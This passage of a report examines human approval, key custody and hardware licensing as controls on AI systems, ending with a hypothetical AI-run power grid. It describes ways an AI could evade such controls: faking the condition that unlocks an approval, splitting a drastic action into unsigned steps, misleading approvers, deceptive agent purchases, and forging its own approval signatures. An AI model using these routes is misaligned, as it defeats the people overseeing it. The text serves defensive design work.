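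AI agents are a more serious difficulty because RAND's limits are defined by numbers of people. One researcher might direct hundreds of agents, each making requests under that person's name. The reviewer may also be an AI system. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If one copy of a model writes a change and another approves it, the two approvals may not be independent, because both copies could share a flaw or fall for the same trick.

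Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the episodes in Anthropic's August report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers.

Thiergart and colleagues answer part of the objection by keeping the agents' experiments outside the weight enclaves. A protected model can propose an experiment and write the code, but the code runs on confined machines elsewhere in the secure network. Code that needs the weights must first pass testing and get a signature. People then review a program once instead of approving each of its thousands of actions. The draft doesn't yet include measures specifically against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Many of its defenses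 against spies would also hinder such a model.

A cap on outgoing data applies to agents and people alike, but it works only while the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Suppose the agents in an enclave together write a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each. That is roughly 350 gigabytes a day, more than the 250-gigabyte compressed copy in the earlier example. A cap high enough for that output would also let a thief disguise the model as agent output and remove it in a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only final results and discarding the model's intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's prototype for checking outputs could also help, because data smuggled out as ordinary text would probably not match what the model would have written.

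## Proposals for AI systems and chips that need signed approval

The weight enclaves in the draft security standard would run only programs that carry a valid signature. Other proposals would apply the same rule to AI chips in general, and to drones, laboratory machines and other equipment that an AI system might control. The hardware would check for approval before acting, but people would still have to decide what to approve and, in most of the proposals, guard a signing key.

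### Devices that check a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building "provable contracts" into dangerous equipment. These are secure hardware that blocks an action unless the action meets a precisely written rule. For example, a machine that makes DNA would not start without a mathematical proof that the job was safe, and an AI chip would not run a program without a proof that the program obeyed the chip's rules. Some contracts would require a digital signature in addition to a proof, or in place of one.

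A proof doesn't depend on a secret, so a thief would have no approval key to steal. Anyone can write a proof, including an untrusted AI system, and the device only has to check the steps. One existing checker is just 300 lines of code.

Keys are still necessary for changing the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a second contract in charge of changes. That contract might set out a voting procedure, and the voters would presumably need keys to prove their identity. They also describe chips that need a steady supply of expiring digital tokens. A regulator would issue the tokens to an approved project and could shut it down by stopping the supply.

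A proof also shows only that a system follows the rule as written. A rule that nobody may enter a computer system without valid credentials is fairly easy to write, but Tegmark and Omohundro accept that "don't harm humans" has no precise mathematical version yet. As an example of poor security, they repeat the story that the Minuteman code was eight zeros. Their method might not have helped there, because a proof that the panel enabled the missiles only for the correct code would have been valid even if that code was all zeros.

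They wrote in 2023 that some parts of their plan did not exist. They prefer fixed rules to human key holders because they expect advanced AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people.

### Several signatures for one training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would start a computation only after several parties had all signed it. The aim would be to stop the riskiest training runs. The signers might include regulators, independent auditors and an international body. The paper calls this idea speculative and suitable only for extreme situations.

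The proposal cites permissive action links as a precedent, describing them as requiring "multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a nuclear weapon. This comparison is loose because a permissive action link can't detect how many people supplied its code, and a pilot flying alone could unlock some bombs. The custodians in Europe who each knew half of a code also all served under the same president, whereas the proposal would give each signer an independent right to refuse. A closer precedent is the rule that allied aircraft got their bombs only after NATO and American commanders had each sent an order.

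A signature covers a particular computation, so a chip could reject a training program that someone had altered after the parties signed it. An unlock code doesn't restrict use in this way, because the crew could use an unlocked bomb against any target.

The signers would need to know enough about the program to judge it, but developers keep those details from their competitors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests cryptographic proofs that reveal chosen facts about a training run and nothing else. Requiring every signature also causes delay. A run that takes months can usually wait a few days for a signer who is traveling, but it can't go ahead if any signer refuses.

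### Licenses that run out

Under *offline licensing*, a regulator approves a chip for a limited amount of use rather than judging each computation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design, in which the license is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a license number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file, and the owner can deliver it to the chip by any route, without an internet connection.

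When the chip starts, it checks that the license is for that chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then counts down the cycles and stops at zero unless it has another license. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the license has to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. An owner who wanted to keep computing could block an order to stop, but blocking a new license would only stop the owner's chip. Letting a license lapse is therefore the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

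In Petrie's design, a chip without a license does no work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers letting an unlicensed chip run at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity would do less damage than a full stop if the regulator could not issue licenses because it had lost its key or had a computer failure.

If the regulator's key leaked, chip owners could write their own licenses. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them. But the chip gets the regulators' public keys only from its firmware, the built-in software that the manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware that accepts different keys or skips the license check. Requiring many regulators to sign licenses would achieve little if one careless company held the firmware key.

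Owners might also save up licenses and continue computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes giving a chip new licenses only after it reports that it has used its old ones. The chip also needs a permanent record of used licenses, but it may have only tens or hundreds of bits of secure memory for this. If the chip had 100 bits and each license used one, weekly licenses would fill the memory in less than two years. Longer-lasting licenses would save memory but give a rogue owner more time before the chip stopped.

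Petrie estimated in 2024 that a first working version would take three months and that existing chips might have licensing within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 such mechanisms, found that regulators could already use licensing to collect reports, but that enforcing it in hardware still needed research.

### Rules that rival states sign

In a 2025 paper, Petrie, Aarne and others go further and propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and several states could jointly control changes to those rules. If someone tried to open the case, it would erase its secret keys. Tegmark and Omohundro note that an attacker can use such defenses to disable the equipment. Nuclear weapons that shut down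 after too many wrong codes have the same weakness.

A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how a processor accepts a change to its rules. Each approver has a complete signing key. The processor ignores signatures from unknown signers, counts each approver only once, and installs the new rules when it has enough valid signatures. This is the simpler alternative to threshold signing.

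New rules can also change who must approve later ones, the kind of change Bybit's thieves exploited. The design can require more signatures for such a change than for a routine one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how states might share control. In its basic arrangement, every approver must sign a change to the rules, and each set of rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If the states have not agreed on new rules by then, the chips lock. One state could therefore threaten to shut down everyone's AI chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could carry out the threat and disable only its rivals' chips.

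To prevent this, the arrangement lets a smaller group extend the old rules, but the size of that group is hard to choose. If any one of five states can grant an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones going in its own data centers. If all five must sign, any one of them can again force a shutdown by refusing. If three must sign, it takes three states working together to secretly extend the old rules or to force a shutdown. Another safeguard would keep each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state couldn't approve two conflicting sets of rules. The details of such a device still need research.

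*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these sealed chips as "conceptual". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines a development project costing $10 million to $100 million, and estimates that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing equipment. The 2026 review still lists the technology as a research priority.

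### Power over everyone's computing

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a licensing scheme for AI agents, says that the holder of the license key "is the governance authority". A government that controlled the key could shut down a critic's computers by not renewing a license. Unlike a nuclear unlock code, which controls weapons kept by the holder's own state, a license key would control other people's property. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that criminals, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might use a remote off-switch to disable important computers.

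Supporters reply that rival parties can share the keys. How well this works depends on how many signatures a license needs. Suppose that five states hold keys, that each has a 10% chance of approving a training run that is too dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless one for political reasons. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a dangerous run gets a license | Chance that a harmless run does not |
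|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the first row as a way to prevent abuse of operating licenses. No state could then turn off another's chips unless the whole group agreed, but one reckless state could license anything. The paper prefers unanimity for changes to the rules, but concedes that the state most willing to take risks would then decide how strict the rules are. Both choices protect better against abuse of power than against dangerous uses of AI.

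The middle row looks best, but it relies on the states deciding independently. Three allies might vote together to slow down a type of chip used mainly by a fourth country. Major states would anticipate this and probably insist on a veto.

Petrie and colleagues describe another protection, which they compare to a bill of rights. The key holders could never withdraw a basic set of permissions. For example, small groups of chips could always run anything, and any chip could run certain approved models. However, if someone found a dangerous loophole in the permissions, nobody could force chip owners to close it.

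Dividing the keys among rival governments is a good safeguard against one government dominating the others. It does less to stop governments from restricting their own citizens, because rivals might readily agree to such restrictions. Permanent permissions for small users would help more with that problem.

States would also have to agree to adopt the system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than technology, since the leading AI countries would have to accept controls inside their own chips. A country that makes chips could leave the system gradually by producing new chips without the locks.

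### Approvals in law and commerce

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd with a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the exception could cover many of the most serious uses.

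The rule is not yet in force. The high-risk part of the Act was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Facephi's *Digital Omnibus* gives the new date for this category as 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't require cryptographic signatures, so an organization could comply by recording two confirmations. The requirement that people confirm "separately" matters more, because a second checker who can see that the first has agreed may look less carefully.

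Signed approval is further along in online shopping. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The protocol lets an AI agent buy things for a user and gives the seller and the payment companies proof that the user agreed. The proof is two signed documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.

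AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two ways for a user to approve a purchase. If the user is present, the merchant signs the final order, and the user sees it on a screen and gives an approval tied to that exact order. If the user is away, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, which might allow one pair of running shoes for up to $120. The mandate contains the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs the final order with its own key and sends the order and the mandate to the merchant, who checks that the order is within the user's limits.

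The screen that asks for the user's consent must run on ordinary, predictable software, without a language model. This is a sensible precaution against an agent showing the user one order and submitting another, as happened with Bybit's transaction page. But the specification lets a single company play every role in a purchase, including running both the agent and the screen. Merchants may also accept an approved agent provider's signature in place of the user's, in which case the mandate proves only that the provider vouched for the purchase.

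Another risk is that an agent could reuse an open mandate, for example to buy shoes from two shops, each of which would see an order within the limit. The specification forbids the agent to present a mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. However, it also treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a payment company would be better placed to enforce the rule.

### How carefully people approve

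A valid signature shows who approved an action, but not that the action is safe or even that the signer read the request. The best recent evidence on how people handle approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with an AI agent. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

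Most requests are harmless, so people could be right to approve most of them. To test whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers caught the command when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

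Requiring more approvers would help, but many dangerous commands would still get through. If five people all had to approve each command, and each independently caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, 48% of dangerous commands would be approved.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI system that decides whether to block an action, and it stopped 89.0% of them. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. The testers did worse on those 116 commands than on the rest, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same things, though six cases are too few to be sure.

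These figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing human approval with its own classifier. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. But real users were not very careful either. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission requests switched off, which gave no more protection than a lock with a nominal code. At some point, 62% of users had switched the requests off or told the tool to stop asking about commands.

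People paid more attention when the tool showed them a whole plan before starting work. They rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. The 39% figure shows that people don't approve everything out of habit, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some probably just wanted the work done differently. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand.

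A classifier also makes mistakes, which attackers can look for. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with attacks designed to get past it. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of them. Anthropic makes the classifier the default for most individual users and small teams, but recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

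Even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell from the request whether an action is safe. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them, so neither a chip nor a person can determine the user's intent from the program alone. To judge the request, the signer would need to know who is asking and what they will do with the results.

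## A custody scheme for an AI approval key, worked through

Suppose an AI system runs the electricity grid in a region with 200 substations. It balances supply and demand all day without asking anyone, but three drastic actions need a person's signature: cutting off a district, disconnecting the region from its neighbors, and putting power back on a dead line, which could kill a repair crew. It requests a signature about twice a month, and some requests are useless unless people approve them within ten minutes. The grid, the scheme and the figures are hypothetical.

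In each substation, a verifying device sits between the AI system and the switches and carries out a drastic action only if the approval is valid. Relays that disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second stay outside the scheme, because nobody could sign an approval that fast.

### Creating the keys and choosing the holders

Each holder has a complete signing key, and the verifying devices count signatures. At a key ceremony, each holder's signing device creates a key and keeps the secret half inside. Technicians load the public halves into the verifying devices, and the holders confirm the public halves by reading out short fingerprints. An outside witness then prints a list of every key the verifying devices accept. If a supplier had left a test key in the software, as happened with many PCs, the list would contain a key that belongs to no holder.

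A 3-of-5 threshold is a sensible start, but if each holder is reachable 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, it would fail for one urgent request in 17. Strict on-call rules might raise each holder's availability to 95%, which would cut failures to one request in 860. Nobody can be on call all year, so the operator needs about 15 people, in three rotating teams of five.

With 15 keys in use, the devices should require three signatures from the same team. If each holder has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that some team has three corrupt members is about 1 in 34,000. If the devices accepted signatures from any three of the 15 holders, the chance of there being three corrupt holders who could sign together would be about 1 in 2,400.

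No more than two members of a team should share a building, a manager or a make of signing device. A blackout that makes the AI system ask for approval may also disable the mobile network their phones rely on. If each holder's chance of being reachable fell to 50%, a team would produce three signatures only half the time. In its guidance on emergency administrator accounts, Microsoft recommends checking that sign-in devices have at least two network paths that can't fail for the same reason. For this grid, one path should be a radio with its own battery.

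### What the verifying device checks

Like an American submarine crew, the grid's devices check two values that come from separate organizations, but here both values depend on the exact action. One is the set of three signatures, and the other is a code from a safety desk, which a separate organization runs with its own meters. The desk calculates the code from the wording of the request and a single-use secret key that it shares with the device.

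A request might go like this:

1. The AI system asks to cut off District 9, up to 60 megawatts, for 30 minutes, starting before 18:10. It numbers the request and signs it with its own key.
2. The on-call holders see the request in fixed wording, beside readings from meters that the AI system doesn't control. They compare the wording by telephone and sign.
3. Meanwhile, the safety desk checks that its own meters show an emergency, and sends its code.
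4. The device confirms that the request number is new, the deadline has not passed, three members of one team have signed, and the code fits the request. Then it opens the switch.

The AI system signs each request so that the records show which system made it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which sets security rules for Australia's government computers, now requires every AI agent to have an identity separate from those of staff and other agents. The devices must never count an agent's signature as an approval.

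The safety desk adds another point of failure. If it answers 99% of requests in time, its late or missing answers will block more requests than missing holders do. A second desk in another city that can send the same code would largely solve this.

### One person to stop, three to release

Any holder, control-room operator or member of the safety desk can stop the AI system without anyone else's signature. Stopping it hands the grid to human operators and leaves the electricity on and the automatic relays working. Restarting it takes three signatures.

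The rules can differ because a wrong stop usually does much less harm than a wrong release. If 30 people can stop the system, and each does so by mistake once in ten years, the grid will have three needless stops a year, or three hours of manual operation if each lasts an hour. Nuclear planners could not accept such a rule so easily, because a force that any one person could stop might fail to deter an attack.

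Stopping still has to be safe. The operator needs enough trained staff to run the grid by hand, and a device halfway through restoring a line should finish or undo the step instead of freezing. If someone keeps stopping the system out of malice, three other holders can restart it and suspend that person's access.

Tenable reproduces what appears to be an older version of NIST's rule on two-person control. That version exempts cases where public safety requires an immediate response. Having separate rules for stopping and releasing makes much of that exemption unnecessary, though cutting off a district can also be urgent.

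### Inspecting, replacing and rehearsing

Once a month, an inspector looks at every signing device and its seal, and has the device sign a random phrase marked as a test. The signature shows that the key still works, which the inspector can't tell by looking. If the inspector can't see a device, the operator suspends its key that day. A team with four keys can still produce three signatures 98.6% of the time, so the inspector has no reason to accept an excuse like the one Clinton's aide gave.

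Each signing device also counts its signatures, and the inspector compares the count with the substations' records. If someone has used a copied key, the records will contain an approval that the genuine device never counted.

Holders get new keys every year, and the operator cancels a key on the day its holder leaves. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing emergency credentials every 90 days, while GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, advises that emergency passwords should not expire. An operator can follow both by putting a new key into service before deleting the old one. If a key expired with no replacement, a substation might have no way to accept an approval during a storm. Automatic cleanup can cause the same problem. A general rule in the Australian manual disables privileged access after 45 days without use, so an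 emergency key that staff test every 90 days would need an exception.

Adding a key to the list takes three signatures from each of two teams and a day's wait, during which any holder can object. If a fire destroyed one team's signing devices, the other two teams could still enroll replacements. Microsoft warns against a lockout in which activating an administrator's powers requires approval, but the only possible approvers have not activated their own powers and so cannot approve.

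Each team rehearses every month with a harmless test switch. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a test only when an organization sets up emergency access, changes fundamental infrastructure or replaces credentials, which seems too rare for a system that relies on people answering their phones. Twelve drills a year can't measure a failure rate of 1%, but they will probably expose a serious problem. If a quarter of requests failed, a team would have only a 3% chance of passing all 12.

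In some drills, the mobile network should be off. In others, the approval should have only two signatures, and the drill succeeds if the switch doesn't move. Such a test would have exposed the nominal code on the Minuteman panels. The holders should also receive some requests that don't match the meters, to see whether they refuse.

### When three holders cannot answer

Engineers can always drive to a substation and move a switch by hand, but that might take 40 minutes. For faster action, the operator could prepare a spare key, approvals signed in advance, or a deputy:

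| Method | What triggers it | How misuse shows | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed spare key | Only two members of any team answer within five minutes | A broken seal and an alert to every holder | The operator cancels the spare and seals a new one |
| Approval signed in advance | A forecast storm, then a dangerous reading on the device's own meter | Records of the reading and of what the AI system did beforehand | The approval expires or reaches its limit |
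| Deputy | The safety desk cannot reach two holders in any team | Call records show that holders were available | The deputy's power ends after two hours, or sooner if three holders answer |

The spare is a complete signing key, not a share of a split key. It counts as one signature, so two holders and the spare can release an action. During the blackout in the earlier example, the spare would raise a team's chance of success from 50% to 81%, if someone can get to the safe. The safe's custodian must not be a holder, so that a release still takes three people. But two corrupt holders could conspire with the custodian, and if the custodian is as likely to be corrupt as a holder, the spare roughly doubles a team's risk of misuse.

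Microsoft's advice for *break-glass* accounts, which administrators use only when their normal ones fail, fits the spare key well. Microsoft recommends at least two such accounts, with credentials in separate fireproof safes and a different sign-in method from everyday accounts. The grid would therefore have two spares from another manufacturer, and the devices would count only one of them toward any approval, so that one person holding both could not supply two approvals. The advice also exempts these accounts from rules that might block a sign-in in an emergency. The spares should likewise work when the company's login server is down.

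Every use of a break-glass account should trigger an alert, and someone should then review whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that records may not show who used a shared emergency account, so staff have to write down who used it, why, and what they did. The custodian must then replace the credentials, because someone else has now seen them, and test the new ones.

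An approval signed in advance can be used without telephoning anyone. Before a storm, three holders and the safety desk might permit the AI system to cut off up to 60 megawatts of demand, once, for 30 minutes. The approval would be valid between 18:00 and 06:00, and only if the grid's frequency fell below 49.5 hertz (the normal value is 50). It would list the circuits the system could cut off, and none of them would supply a hospital. If an average home uses one kilowatt, the worst misuse of this approval would leave 60,000 homes without power for half an hour.

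The weak point is that an AI system controlling power stations could cause the low frequency itself and so meet the condition for using the approval. The reviewers therefore need to see what it did in the minutes before. As with the internet's root signatures, canceling an approval may be impossible if the device is out of contact, so each approval should last one night, not the whole winter.

A deputy, such as the supervisor of a backup control room, is the riskiest choice because one person decides. The deputy should not judge whether the holders are unreachable, so the device would accept the deputy's signature only with a special code from the safety desk. An attacker could still cut the holders' communications, as the plotters cut Gorbachev's, and then deceive the deputy. The deputy should be able to cut power to a district, which is easy to undo, but not turn on power to a line where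 people may be working.

The deputy's power ends automatically. NIST recommends the same for emergency accounts that an organization creates during a crisis, so that they don't stay active until an administrator remembers to remove them. It lets permanent accounts of last resort remain available, and the spare key belongs with those.

The spare key is the best default because three people still have to agree. Approvals signed in advance suit foreseeable dangers. The operator should use a deputy only during a long breakdown in which it cannot find even two holders.

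### Choosing an algorithm that can be replaced

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that each had found, while testing unreleased AI models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are still moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

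Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most digital signatures. The companies' statement doesn't confirm this, but a new approval key can easily avoid both families.

If the signature algorithm were broken, an attacker could forge all 15 holders' signatures from their public keys, without stealing or tampering with any signing device. Raising the threshold would not help, but the safety desk's code would, because it relies on a one-time secret and doesn't use the same mathematics. The inspector would also detect the forgery by comparing signature counts, though only afterwards.

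The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. In November 2026, however, Anthropic published a method by which a quantum computer could attack the kind of mathematical problem behind ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps even against the smallest version, so it is far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users to change nothing now but to prepare for a new key size or algorithm. HAWK, a less established post-quantum signature scheme, fared worse. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens it.

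CIRG recommends the highest security level that a system can support and encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. The grid's holders could sign each request twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard built from functions that reduce messages to short digests. The device must require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

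The drawback is that the signatures are large. At the highest security level, each holder's two signatures take up about 34 kilobytes, so three holders send about 103 kilobytes. A normal connection can carry that easily, but a backup radio that sends 1,200 bits a second would need more than 11 minutes, which is longer than the whole time limit. The operator would have to buy a faster radio or choose a smaller version of SLH-DSA.

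Even a good pair of algorithms may not last as long as the equipment, which could stay in a substation for 20 years. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency's advisory treated the ability to replace an algorithm and the algorithm's strength as equally important. If the grid's devices could use only one algorithm, a crew replacing four devices a day would need 50 working days to cover every substation. Until the crew finished, the operator would have to switch off the AI system's drastic powers or rely on the safety desk alone.

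The ability to change algorithms also gives attackers a new target. If they can forge signatures under the old algorithm, they can forge an order to install a weaker one. A change should therefore require a code from the safety desk as well as the holders' signatures, and a device should never return to an algorithm that the operator has retired. The manufacturer's key for software updates needs the same protection, as it does with AI chips.

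Changing signatures is less urgent than changing encryption in one respect. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, but a signature forged in 2035 is useless for a request that expired in 2027. The operator must finish the change before someone can forge a signature, though it may not learn when that becomes possible.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

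The grid's holders see about two dozen requests a year, so they have time to handle each one carefully. Many AI systems would need thousands of approvals a day. If three people each spent a minute on each of 3,000 daily requests, they would need 150 hours a day in total, and the Claude Code experiment suggests that they would soon stop noticing the dangerous ones. So the list of actions that need a signature has to be short. An AI system might then achieve the result of a listed action through steps that don't need a signature, for example by cutting off District 9 one street at a time. The devices should add up small actions and require a signature when the total passes a limit.

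Another difference from a missile is that the AI system itself asks for approval. It chooses when to ask and describes the emergency, and it may argue better than the people it asks. Fixed wording, separate meters and a ban on private conversations with holders limit its influence, but they also deprive holders of information they might need, such as why the system chose District 9 over District 4. The holders could ask a human engineer, but that would use up some of their ten minutes.

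Unlike a missile, an AI system can look for flaws in its own lock. AI models found the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, so the system that needs the signature might one day be able to forge it. The grid's AI system should have no way to change the software on the verifying devices, and people should test those devices against the strongest AI models they can get.

Finally, a nuclear order passes through people who can refuse it. A crew that received a launch order on a quiet morning might well hesitate, as Forsyth and his captain had agreed to do, but a verifying device acts within milliseconds of receiving a valid approval, however strange the circumstances. For a dead line, the operator can make a person the last step again by having an engineer at the substation telephone the repair crew, hear that everyone is clear, and only then turn a key.
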